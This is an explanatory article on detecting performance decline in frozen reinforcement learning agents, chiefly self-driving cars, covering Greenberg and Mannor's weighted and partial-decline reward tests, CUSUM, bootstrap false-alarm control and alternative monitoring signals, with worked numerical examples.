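# Performance awareness in reinforcement learning: noticing that an agent is failing before it does harm

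## What does it mean for a trained agent to falter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives feedback. Researchers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and, increasingly, the software that drives cars. Performance awareness means noticing, after training, that an agent has begun to do its job worse or is about to fail outright. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) gave the subject this name in the slides of a conference talk, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL*, where they also set the requirement to notice defects as soon as possible.

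### A car trip as a learning problem

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system from the chipmaker Qualcomm, in which a car has to cross a town to reach an address. At each time step the car receives an observation, mainly a camera image, its own speed and a navigation instruction, and responds with an action. CLEAR's actions are small corrections to a planned path and a target speed, rather than direct settings for steering, throttle and brake. An ordinary controller turns the corrected plan into those settings. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation, here a neural network. An episode is one complete trip, whether it ends at the address or in a crash.

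After each action the simulator moves the world on by one step and returns a reward, the number that scores that step. In CLEAR the reward at time *t* is

r_t = RC_t × (product of the p_t) − P

where RC_t measures progress along the route, each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault, and P is a large penalty for a collision or a run red light, which also ends the episode. Suppose a stretch of road is worth 1 point and the car covers it with one fault factor at 0.5. It earns half a point. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected sum of rewards over the trip, with later rewards counting slightly less, becomes as large as possible.

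Designers choose what goes into the reward formula, so the reward reflects only the faults they decided to score. If the formula leaves out comfort, a car that brakes late and hard at every junction may still receive the maximum reward.

### Train, freeze, test, deploy

An agent learns by trying actions whose results are uncertain, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Some of these actions will be bad. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Developers therefore use simulators, where a collision only means a restart. Shi and colleagues ran 64 simulated environments in parallel for about six days and gathered 100 million samples.

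Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers train the policy, freeze it, test it and put it to work. Freezing means that nobody trains or changes the policy while it is in use. In a post about his work with Mannor, Greenberg suggests keeping recordings from the test period as a reference dataset, a set of episodes of acceptable performance against which to compare new behaviour.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) is motivated by the case of an autonomous car that starts to act suspiciously with a passenger inside. The car can't be retrained at that moment. Exploration would mean trying manoeuvres with unknown results on a public road, and training can take millions of episodes, while the passenger is in the middle of one. Any policy changed during the trip would also be untested. The remaining option is to notice the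 problem and hand over to a fallback, such as a human driver, a simpler controller or a safe stop. Greenberg and Mannor put the time available at tens of episodes for most changes and less than one episode for critical failures.

### Why a frozen policy gets worse

A frozen network does not wear out. Give it the same input a year later and it will choose as it did before. Deterioration, a lasting fall in performance compared with a recorded period of good performance, therefore has to start with a change in what surrounds the network or in what reaches it. Greenberg separates three causes, each with a driving example:

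- The surroundings change, as when the weather turns into something the car has not met.
- The machine itself changes, as when its brakes wear.
- The agent reaches situations it never trained on, such as a new geographic area.

These causes show up in different ways. Worn brakes change how the car responds to a command but may not change the camera images. In a new district, the car responds as usual, but the images are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the agent's training data. Snow changes both, because it alters the look of the road and the grip of the tyres. Performance can also drop suddenly or gradually, and the drop may affect only part of a trip. When Greenberg and Mannor changed gravity, body mass and the penalty for movement for a simulated running robot, some changes lowered its rewards fairly evenly across the episode, while others lowered them mostly in certain stretches.

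Of the causes of faltering in driving, unfamiliar situations have been measured most cleanly. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in the driving simulator CARLA. The routes in each pair share the same road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an altered version, for example with an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The team ran seven learned driving models on both routes. They combined the driving score and the share of routes completed successfully into a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low.

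On the unfamiliar routes, this combined measure fell by an average of 16.3% across the seven models, and the success rate alone fell by 22.8%. These are relative changes, so SimLingo's drop from 80.9 to 62.2 counts as a loss of 23.1%. The model with the smallest loss, 7.7%, was mediocre on the familiar routes too. PlanT 2.0, the best of the seven on familiar routes, had the largest loss, 25.0%. It gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor perception cannot be the whole explanation. Another model, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. When a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models' scores fell from around 100 to zero.

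A rule-based driver with the same privileged information lost only 1.7%, so the altered routes were passable, though the team had extended that driver to handle the new scenarios. No policy in the experiment declined over time, because the study compares two sets of routes. The 16.3% is best read as the loss for models of this generation when they meet certain unexpected situations in simulation. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their figures transfer to real roads.

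### Slow decline and imminent failure

Detecting that an agent has deteriorated is a different task from predicting that it is about to crash. If a robotaxi's brake pads are worn, for example, each stop takes slightly longer and each trip scores slightly lower, but no single trip looks alarming. The decline shows only when someone compares many recent trips with the reference dataset, and an alarm raised a day after the wear began may still be early enough.

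A well-maintained self-driving car can still plan a path through a stationary lorry. If its last thousand trips went as well as ever, there is no decline to detect, and an alarm is useful only if it comes in the few seconds before impact. Detecting decline and predicting an imminent failure are therefore different tasks, and a monitor (any procedure that watches an agent in use and can raise an alarm) may do well at one and be no help with the other. Greenberg and Mannor work on decline, although their test can raise an alarm before the first episode ends.

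Four measures describe how good an alarm is, and an invented test can illustrate them. Suppose a monitor gives every moment of a trip a risk score between 0 and 1 and sounds an alarm when the score passes 0.65. Engineers replay five recorded trips. Three were uneventful, with peak scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Two ended in collisions, with peak scores of 0.6 and 0.9 before impact.

The false alarm rate is how often the monitor sounds an alarm when nothing is wrong, per stated period or number of cases. Here it is one in three uneventful trips. Suppose that on the trip with the 0.9 peak, a brake fault began at second 100, the alarm sounded at second 112 and the car hit something at second 115. The detection delay, from the start of the problem to the alarm, was 12 seconds. The lead time, from the alarm to the failure, was 3 seconds. The monitor sounded no alarm on the trip with the other collision.

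AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two bad trips and three good ones make six pairs, and the bad trip has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the engineers raise the threshold to 0.8, the false alarm disappears, but the score may not reach 0.8 until second 114, which leaves one second to act. The AUROC is still 0.83 because it depends only on how the trips rank, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the warning comes in time.

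The period over which a false alarm rate is measured matters just as much. Greenberg and Mannor limit the probability of any false alarm over a stated number of episodes, and Greenberg reports that their tuned monitors stayed at about 5% per run of 50 episodes. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each episode would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 independent episodes.

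### What a monitor can watch

The signals differ in what access a monitor needs and how soon they can give a warning. The timescales below are rough.

| Signal | What the monitor needs | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A way to score each step in use, and a reference dataset | Part of an episode to tens of episodes |
| Inputs | Live sensor data, and a sample or summary of the training data | Under a second to a few seconds |
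| Dynamics | Actions and their results, with a model of what should have followed | Seconds to several episodes |
| The agent's own estimates | The inside of the network, or several separately trained networks | From a single step upwards |
| Planned trajectories | The path the policy proposes, and a separate picture of the scene | Before the car follows the path |
| Fleet records | Logs and incident reports from many vehicles | Days to months |

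Monitoring rewards requires the least access to the agent. Greenberg and Mannor's test needs no knowledge of the policy or the environment, but someone still has to compute the reward while the agent is in use. A simulator has exact distances and a record of every collision, whereas a car on the road has to estimate these with sensors that may themselves be faulty. Monitoring the agent's own estimates requires the most access, because a monitor may have to read the network's internal representation, the numbers between its input and its output, which a supplier may not let an outside party see.

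Planned trajectories are useful for driving because they can be checked before the car moves. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system from four American universities, evaluates each path a driving policy proposes on collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. It uses a separate detection module so that the check does not share all of the policy's blind spots. The robotaxi operator Waymo uses the last two signals in the table. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and an automated "Critic" that looks for poor driving in the millions of road miles the fleet covers each week.

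### Reinforcement learning in today's driving systems

Much of the recent work on driving combines reinforcement learning with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded expert behaviour instead of maximising a reward. Shi and colleagues write that policies combining vision, language and driving still learn largely by imitation. Imitation is also the usual starting point for an end-to-end driving policy, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path or controls. CLEAR begins with imitation and then adds reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of long simulated routes, the imitation-only version succeeded on none and the finished system succeeded on 25%.

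Commercial developers describe similar mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trains a model first on recorded driving and then with a reward whose terms include penalties for collisions, jerky motion and departure from the expert's path. NVIDIA has driven the model on city streets. Tesla's *Article 39* describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving, but the company's April 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), announce an upgraded reinforcement learning stage.

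Some developers rely more on simulated experience. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a driving policy trained by self-play, in which simulated road users interact for billions of hours overnight. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest account of how training fits into a release cycle. The driving software learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, a system called the Critic flags weak driving in fleet logs, and the company tests each improvement in simulation before releasing the new version. Waymo repeats this cycle of training, freezing, testing and deploying with every update. Neither company's posts specify the reward, so outsiders cannot judge from them what the training favours.

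Researchers have tested many published driving monitors on policies that learned by imitation, because imitation is so common. *AutoAgent0*, for example, wraps frozen policies that learned largely from demonstrations of normal driving. Evidence of this kind can still be relevant to reinforcement learning. Greenberg and Mannor observe that once an agent is fixed, its rewards are a random process with no decisions left in it, and their test treats those rewards like any other series of measurements taken in episodes. A check on planned paths also doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, since a path through a lorry is dangerous whichever method produced it.

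Monitors don't transfer perfectly from one policy to another. An alarm threshold set using one policy's records has to be reset for another, because the two will brake, steer and err differently. Monitors that use a network's internal representation are harder to transfer, since training shapes that representation. Some signals have no counterpart in the other policy. For example, many reinforcement learning agents estimate future reward, but a policy that only learned to copy doesn't need such an estimate.

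## How can falling rewards show that an agent is getting worse?

A common way to catch a slow decline is to compare the average reward of recent episodes with the average in the reference dataset. If a delivery robot used to earn 80 points per trip and now earns 74, something is probably wrong. This comparison finds large drops but is bad at finding small ones, because an average gives every moment of an episode equal weight, and some moments reveal far more about the agent's condition than others.

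### Why the average hides a decline

A self-driving car might travel along an empty ring road and through a crowded town centre every day. Its reward on the ring road is almost the same each day, but its reward in the centre varies with pedestrians, parked vans and traffic lights. If worn brakes lower the reward by a fifth of a point on each stretch, the drop soon becomes visible on the ring road but is hidden by the ordinary variation in the centre. When the two rewards are added together, that variation hides the drop on the ring road too.

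Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each from one frozen agent in HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot on which they later tested their method. The variance of the rewards (their average squared distance from the mean) kept changing throughout the episode. Rewards were also correlated, positively or negatively, with rewards hundreds of steps later. The strength of the correlation depended on where in the episode the two rewards fell, as well as on the gap between them.

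Standard tests for a falling mean, including the running-sum test CUSUM, assume that all measurements are independent and come from one distribution. Rewards within an episode break both assumptions. Engineers can get around this by using each episode's total reward as a single measurement, since separate episodes may well be independent. But then the test can't detect a drop until the episode ends, and the total doesn't show where in the episode the reward fell.

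### Treating an episode as a list of numbers

Greenberg and Mannor keep the assumption that episodes are independent and drop every assumption about what happens inside them. An episode of *T* steps is a list of *T* random rewards. Two quantities describe it:

- The mean vector μ has *T* entries, one for the typical reward at each step.
- The covariance matrix Σ is a *T* × *T* table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each step, and every other entry measures how far two steps rise and fall together.

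A record of several episodes is then one long list. Its covariance matrix has copies of Σ along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, because different episodes don't influence each other. If the record stops partway through an episode, the last copy of Σ covers only the steps seen so far, so the test can raise an alarm before the first episode is over.

Both μ and Σ are estimated from the reference dataset. The number of values in Σ grows quickly with the length of the episode, and 1,000 steps would require 500,500 separate variances and covariances. Greenberg and Mannor therefore averaged the HalfCheetah rewards over intervals of 25 steps, which left 40 intervals and 820 values. They also checked how many recorded episodes the method needs. With 100 episodes, the largest weights went to the right intervals, but some of the smaller ones were erratic. With 300, the false alarm rate was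 reliable, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000.

### Deriving the weights

The simplest kind of deterioration is a uniform decline, in which the mean reward at every step falls by the same amount ε while Σ stays the same. To detect it, a monitor can compute how likely the observed rewards are if the means have fallen by ε and how likely they are if nothing has changed. It divides the first likelihood by the second and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm probability has greater power, meaning a greater chance of detecting a real decline.

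If the rewards *x* follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to many linked quantities), their likelihood is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Under the second hypothesis μ becomes μ − ε**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. Twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second then comes to

2ε · **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ε² · **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**

The second term does not contain the observed rewards at all. The first contains them only in the combination **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is a weighted sum of the rewards with weights

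W = **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹

Greenberg and Mannor prove that when the rewards are normally distributed and the decline is uniform, the best possible test is to compute this weighted sum and raise the alarm when it is too low. The weights do not depend on the size of the drop, ε, so an engineer doesn't have to guess in advance how bad the decline will be.

When steps are uncorrelated, each weight is 1 divided by the variance of that step, so noisy steps count for little. Correlation can also make a weight negative. Suppose two stretches of a trip have variances 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, because heavy traffic slows the car on both and affects the second more. The weights are then about 1.67 and −0.42. A high reward on the second stretch is a sign of light traffic, so the car should have done well on the first stretch too. The negative weight subtracts part of the second reward, which removes some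 of the effect of traffic from the first.

### How much the weights help

Rewards are rarely normally distributed, so the weighted test may not be the best of all tests. Greenberg and Mannor prove that it still detects a uniform decline at least as well as the plain mean does, provided that the monitor uses data from many episodes. This is because sums over many independent episodes approach a normal distribution, however the individual rewards are distributed.

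Let *K* be the number of episodes and let the reward at each step fall by ε/√K. As *K* grows, the chance of detection approaches

- Φ(q + εT / √(**1**ᵀΣ**1**)) for the plain mean
- Φ(q + ε√(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)) for the weighted mean

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and *q* is the threshold for the chosen false alarm probability (−1.645 for 5%). The drop in the formula shrinks with √K only because, with enough episodes, either method becomes certain to find any fixed drop.

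In the earlier example of the ring road and the town centre, suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 100. Both rewards fall by 0.2, and the monitor uses 100 episodes and has a 5% false alarm probability. Since 0.2 = ε/√100, ε is 2.

For the plain mean, the entries of Σ sum to 101, so the formula gives Φ(−1.645 + 4/√101) = Φ(−1.247), or about 11%, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms alone. For the weighted mean of the same 100 episodes, the weights 1 and 0.01 sum to 1.01, so the formula gives Φ(−1.645 + 2√1.01) = Φ(0.365), or about 64%.

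Greenberg and Mannor measure the advantage by

G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**) / T²

which here is 1.01 × 101 / 4, or about 25.5. It has a practical meaning: the plain mean needs G² times as many episodes to reach the same chance of detection. In this example it would need about 2,550 trips to do what the weighted mean does with 100.

The size of G² depends on the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much the rewards vary along each independent pattern of variation. If the steps are uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are the variances of the individual steps. Greenberg and Mannor show that G² equals 1 plus a weighted sum of the squared differences between eigenvalues, so the weighted test helps more when the noise is uneven. Their proof takes every weight in that sum to be strictly positive, which is slightly too strong. Two equally noisy steps with a positive correlation have different eigenvalues,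 but the best test weights for them are equal and G² is exactly 1, so correlation alone does not guarantee a gain. An engineer can calculate G² from the reference dataset before installing a monitor, and if it is close to 1, the plain average will do almost as well.

### When only part of the episode gets worse

The weights above suit a decline that affects every step. They can do harm when the decline is uneven, because they depend on how easily a change at each step can be detected, not on how much that step matters. In driving, for example, rewards probably vary most at busy junctions, where a decline would also be most dangerous, so the weighted test would give those steps the least weight.

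The table shows how bad this can be in the two-step example, giving the chance of detecting each of three declines after 100 episodes. In the last column, both tests run together, each with a 2.5% false alarm probability to keep the total within 5%.

| Change in mean reward | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps fall by 0.2 | 11% | 64% | 54% |
| Only the noisy step falls, by 2 | 64% | 7% | 52% |
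| The noisy step falls by 2, the quiet one rises by 0.1 | 60% | under 1% | 47% |

In the third row the agent has become worse overall, but the weighted mean goes up because the small improvement on the quiet step outweighs a loss twenty times as large.

One of Greenberg and Mannor's two remedies, the partial-decline test, assumes that the reward has fallen at some unknown subset of steps. It subtracts the usual rewards μ from the observed ones and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹, which gives each step an adjusted score. It adds up each step's scores across episodes, then sums only the lowest totals, up to a chosen share *p* of all the steps. With ten steps and *p* = 0.9, for example, it ignores the step with the highest total. When rewards are normally distributed and the decline is small, the test comes close to the best possible power. Greenberg and Mannor used *p* = 0.9 in all their experiments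 because a low value discards too much information when the decline is widespread.

Leaving out a tenth of the steps helps if a few misleading ones hide the decline, but it helps less if the noise is extremely uneven. In the two-step example with *p* = 0.5, the test keeps only the lower of the two adjusted scores. The quiet step's score varies ten times as widely as the noisy step's, so the alarm threshold depends on the quiet step's score alone, and the test still misses the decline in the third row.

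The other remedy is a mixed test, which runs several tests side by side and raises the alarm when any of them gives a sufficiently extreme result. The paper's main text lists the plain mean, the partial-decline test and Hotelling's test, a standard check for any kind of shift in a set of averages. An appendix on implementation names only the first two. In both versions, as in the last column of the table, each test has to be a little stricter. This loses some power against the decline that suits one test best, but the combination no longer fails completely against the others.

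### Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Greenberg and Mannor compared three tests of their own with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test on three simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained an agent with a standard algorithm, stopped training it and recorded its rewards as a reference. They then changed the environment, for example by raising the penalty for using force (the control cost), adding noise to the agent's actions or altering its body.

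| Task | Goal | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per run | Look-back periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole pointing upwards | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 episodes |
| HalfCheetah | Run as fast as possible | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 and 50 episodes |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 episodes |

Each scenario ran 100 times. Every run began with unchanged episodes, so the monitor was already running when the change occurred, and the tests ran between 10 and 40 times per episode. Resampling whole reference episodes gave each test a threshold that kept the chance of a false alarm near 5% per run, so the tests could be compared fairly.

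In most scenarios, the new tests detected the decline more often and sooner than the three standard tests. They detected every increase in control cost in all three tasks, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests missed most of them. In Pendulum, where the control cost rose in steps from 110% to 300% of its original value, the plain mean did not detect the change even at 300%.

The cause is the same as in the two-step example, but far more extreme. The variance of the Pendulum rewards differs between steps by a factor of up to 100,000, and the control cost is normally a small part of the reward. If two uncorrelated steps had variances that far apart, G² would be about 25,000. The gain depends on how unevenly the noise is spread, and Pendulum is an unusually favourable case, so the paper's claim of improvements "by orders of magnitude" may not hold for other tasks.

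In HalfCheetah, the noisiest rewards come late in the episode, and in some scenarios the three standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with a complete episode of 1,000, or even with ten complete episodes. Similarly, in the two-step example, a plain mean of the quiet step alone would detect the drop about 64% of the time, and including the noisy step cuts this to 11%. The weighted and partial-decline tests did not have this problem.

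Looking back over two periods at once also helped. When the control cost in HalfCheetah rose by 30%, the tests over the last 5 episodes detected it quickly. A 10% rise was too small to detect over 5 episodes and only showed up over 50.

The weighted test failed most clearly when the team lengthened the pole in Pendulum. Some rewards fell, but those with the largest weights rose slightly, as in the third row of the table above, so the test missed the decline. The partial-decline test handled a milder form of this problem in HalfCheetah, where increased gravity affected some parts of the episode more than others, but the weights in Pendulum were too extreme for it. Only the mixed test gave reasonable results in every scenario, and it never did much worse than the best of the tests it combines, so it is the sensible default for an operator who doesn't know what will go wrong.

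Shortening the pole had the opposite result. The tests that use the covariance matrix raised alarms even when the episode's average reward went up, because the rewards at a few heavily weighted steps had fallen. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage because it can expose a small change before it grows into a harmful one. That is reasonable if the alarm leads to an inspection, but passengers would call it a false alarm if it stopped a car that was earning more reward than before.

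In these simulated experiments, each change took effect at full strength immediately, whereas a car's brakes wear out over months. The simulator also supplied an exact reward at every step. The experiments show that the method works on rewards that are neither independent nor normally distributed, but they provide little evidence of how large the gain would be for a car.

### Are real trips independent?

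Greenberg explains in his post that the method has two main assumptions. Episodes must be independent and follow the same distribution, and a trusted reference dataset must exist. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy in a simulator, where each episode begins from a fresh random state.

Consecutive trips on real roads share the weather, the roadworks and the time of day. A rainy week lowers the reward of every trip in it, so an average over 50 trips varies more than it would if the trips were independent. If every pair among 50 trips had a correlation of just 0.05, a single test on their plain mean would give a false alarm about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Resampling trips one by one would not reveal the problem, because it removes the correlation between them.

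The mean vector and covariance matrix are also less suitable when episodes follow different courses, because they compare step 300 of one episode with step 300 of another. This makes sense in HalfCheetah, where every episode follows the same course. But one taxi trip may be on a motorway at step 300 and another in a car park, so the matrix would mix unrelated situations. A shuttle bus on a fixed route fits the model much better, especially if engineers divide its trips by position along the route rather than by time.

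Greenberg and Mannor partly answer this objection. The method needs a set of independent examples of the same process, but an episode doesn't have to be a trip and the system doesn't have to restart. The examples could be records from other copies of a machine that runs without a break. An operator could treat one car's full day as an episode and use other cars' days as the reference. This removes the link between consecutive trips of one car, but cars in the same city still drive through the same rain, so the reference would have to cover many days and places. The optimality result for normal rewards covers a single long episode, but the large-sample result that favours the weighted mean does not.

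### Who decides what counts as normal?

An alarm means that rewards are lower than in the reference dataset. If the agent already had a fault when engineers recorded that data, the fault counts as normal. If they made all the recordings in summer, the first snow will trigger an alarm. The car may be driving worse in the snow, or rewards may have fallen only because traffic is slower.

When no period is certified as good, one option is to search the whole record for a point at which something changed. Li, Shi and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the London School of Economics, developed a test of this kind that checks whether the optimal Q-function has stayed the same over time. The optimal Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain situation and making the best possible choices from then on. The test uses only recorded data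 and needs no model of the environment.

However, a change in the best achievable reward probably makes retraining worthwhile but doesn't show whether the frozen policy has become worse. The policy can also do worse while the best achievable reward stays the same, for example when a fault in the agent's own software lowers its rewards but the task hasn't changed. *DARLING* (2026) likewise belongs to research on agents that keep learning, where detecting a change helps the agent adapt. When nobody may alter the policy during a trip, comparing its rewards with those from a reference period comes closer to telling the operator what they need to know.

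### When there is no reward to watch

The most serious practical objection to monitoring rewards is that many agents are given no reward once they leave the simulator. A car has to calculate its reward from what its own sensors pick up, so if it fails to detect a cyclist, the reward will not include the near miss. Other feedback comes late. A passenger's complaint may arrive the next day, and an insurance claim weeks afterwards. A reward that leaves out something important can also stay high while the agent behaves badly, in which case no test for falling rewards will detect the problem.

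The reference data can miss rare events. If a collision happens once in 10,000 trips, a reference dataset of 300 trips will probably contain none, so the covariance matrix won't reflect the largest penalty in the formula. The method also requires an invertible matrix, which rules out steps whose reward never varies in the reference data. Such a monitor has to rely on the smaller, everyday parts of the reward, such as progress and smoothness.

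The simplest solution is to monitor something other than rewards. The mathematics does not require the numbers to be rewards, and the title of an earlier version of the paper, Greenberg and Mannor's *Drift Detection in Episodic Data*, reflects this broader use. An operator could monitor braking distance, sideways error in the lane or the time taken to clear a junction, reversing the sign where a higher number is worse. One test can combine several of these measurements, but there is then much more to estimate. Five signals over 40 intervals produce 200 numbers per episode, which have 20,100 variances and covariances, compared with 820 for a single signal.

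A more ambitious approach is to build a substitute for the missing reward. In *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues (2024) propose the "hindsight approximate reward", a score that uses only the agent's states and actions. They designed it for robots, stock trading and recommendation systems, where feedback is often missing or delayed. A Bayesian detector tracks the score and updates its estimate of whether the environment has changed. They report that the detector found a range of changes in control tasks more effectively than baseline tests did, whether it tracked this score or the expected reward.

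This is encouraging, but it comes from a workshop paper on control tasks. Better statistics also cannot fix a substitute's dependence on the states that the agent records. If worn brakes make a car stop late, its recorded speeds and positions will show it, but if a dirty camera hides a pedestrian, the recorded state and the score will both look fine.

In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), who all work for the private company Semarx Research, argue for monitoring agents without using rewards. Their monitor measures how well observations and actions predict what happens next, and how well the outcome identifies what came before it. They trained 21 HalfCheetah agents and subjected each to eight kinds of disturbance, for a total of 168 trials. Their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while one based on average reward over a sliding window detected 44.0%.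 Their monitor also had a shorter median detection delay, at 42 windows compared with 184.

The low figure for reward monitoring is plausible, since a policy can compensate for moderate sensor noise without losing much reward. But the comparison doesn't show that any one of the new monitor's four measurements is better than reward. The new monitor raises an alarm when any of the four moves more than three standard deviations from normal, while the reward monitor uses only one measurement. Four independent measurements that each caught 44% of the disturbances would together catch 1 − 0.56⁴, or about 90%. Four measurements also have four chances to give a false alarm, so using the same threshold for each doesn't make the two monitors equally strict.

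Hafez and colleagues did not include Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test in their comparison, though it would have been a stronger baseline. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), attributes the slow response of reward monitoring to the way reward adds up outcomes over many steps, so that a fault becomes visible only after failures have accumulated. That is true of a total taken over a window, but less true of a test that weights individual steps. In HalfCheetah, such a test can run 40 times per episode and raise an alarm as soon as the less noisy early rewards begin to fall.

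## How can a monitor check all the time without too many false alarms?

A 5% false alarm probability normally refers to a single use of a test. A monitor repeats its test continually, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. In the HalfCheetah experiments, Greenberg and Mannor checked the rewards 40 times per episode over runs of 50 episodes, or 2,000 times per run. If each check had a 5% false alarm probability, a run without any fault would produce 100 false alarms on average.

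If a monitor runs *k* independent checks, each with false alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^k. When α is 5%, that chance passes one half after 14 checks, about a third of the way through the first HalfCheetah episode. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of the automated judges that score language models' answers, shows the effect on real data. A routine comparison of recent averages, repeated without any correction, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

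The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed probability of a false alarm by the number of checks. If a run has 2,000 checks and a 5% limit, each check is allowed a 0.0025% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the whole run within the limit however the checks depend on each other, but it is usually far too strict. Two consecutive checks over the last 50 episodes typically differ by 25 steps out of about 50,000, so they nearly always agree. Counting them as separate risks loses most of the monitor's power to detect a real decline.

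### CUSUM and the price of patience

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed for continuous checking. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and it became a popular tool in industrial quality control. Take the delivery robot that used to earn 80 points per trip, and suppose its rewards have a standard deviation of 6. The operator wants to know if the average falls to 74. After each trip, with reward x_n, the monitor updates a running sum:

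S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + (80 − x_n)/6 − 0.5)

The fraction is the shortfall in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5, half the drop the operator wants to find, makes the sum drift downwards while the robot is healthy and upwards once its average has fallen to 74. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of good trips doesn't build up credit that would hide a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 4. In this invented record, the fault begins on trip 5:

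| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 82 | 75 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 70 | 78 | 72 | 74 | 71 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.67 | 3.17 | 4.17 |

The alarm goes off on trip 11, the seventh trip with the fault. No single trip stood out, since even the worst was less than two standard deviations below normal.

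A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. Engineers often describe the false alarms by the average run length, the average time until a false alarm when nothing changes. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed rewards gives these values for the robot:

| Threshold | Average trips until a false alarm | Average trips to detect a fall to 74 |
|---|---|---|
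| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer, which is worthwhile if a fault can safely go undetected for another eight trips. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. If the average falls by only 3 points, the delay is about 27 trips at a threshold of 4 and 84 at a threshold of 8.

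*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites the classical result that no method with the same average run length as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case average delay, provided that the distributions before and after the change are both known. The result also assumes that measurements are independent, but trips in the same rainy week are not. If neighbouring trips had a correlation of 0.5, halving with each further trip, the robot's monitor would raise false alarms roughly ten times as often as in the table.

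### Rehearsing the whole run

Greenberg and Mannor's answer to dependent rewards is to rehearse the monitoring on recorded data before the agent goes into use. They call the method BFAR, for bootstrap for false alarm rate control. A bootstrap creates artificial datasets by drawing repeatedly from a real one. Theirs draws whole episodes, so the correlations between steps within an episode survive. For HalfCheetah it works as follows:

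1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the 10,000 in the reference dataset, allowing repeats, and join them into one sequence. The first 50 fill the longest look-back period and the other 50 play the part of the monitored run.
2. Carry out every check that the real monitor would make, for each look-back period and each test. Convert each result into a p-value, the chance of a result at least as low when nothing is wrong.
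3. Record only the smallest p-value in the whole run.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold at the value that 5% of the recorded minimums fall below.

In use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a p-value falls below this threshold. Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 healthy runs and the 50th smallest of their minimum p-values is 0.0004. With the threshold set at that value, about 50 of the runs would have set off an alarm, which is the intended 5%. The simulated checks overlap as the real ones do, so the threshold doesn't have to be as strict as Bonferroni's, which treats the checks as separate.

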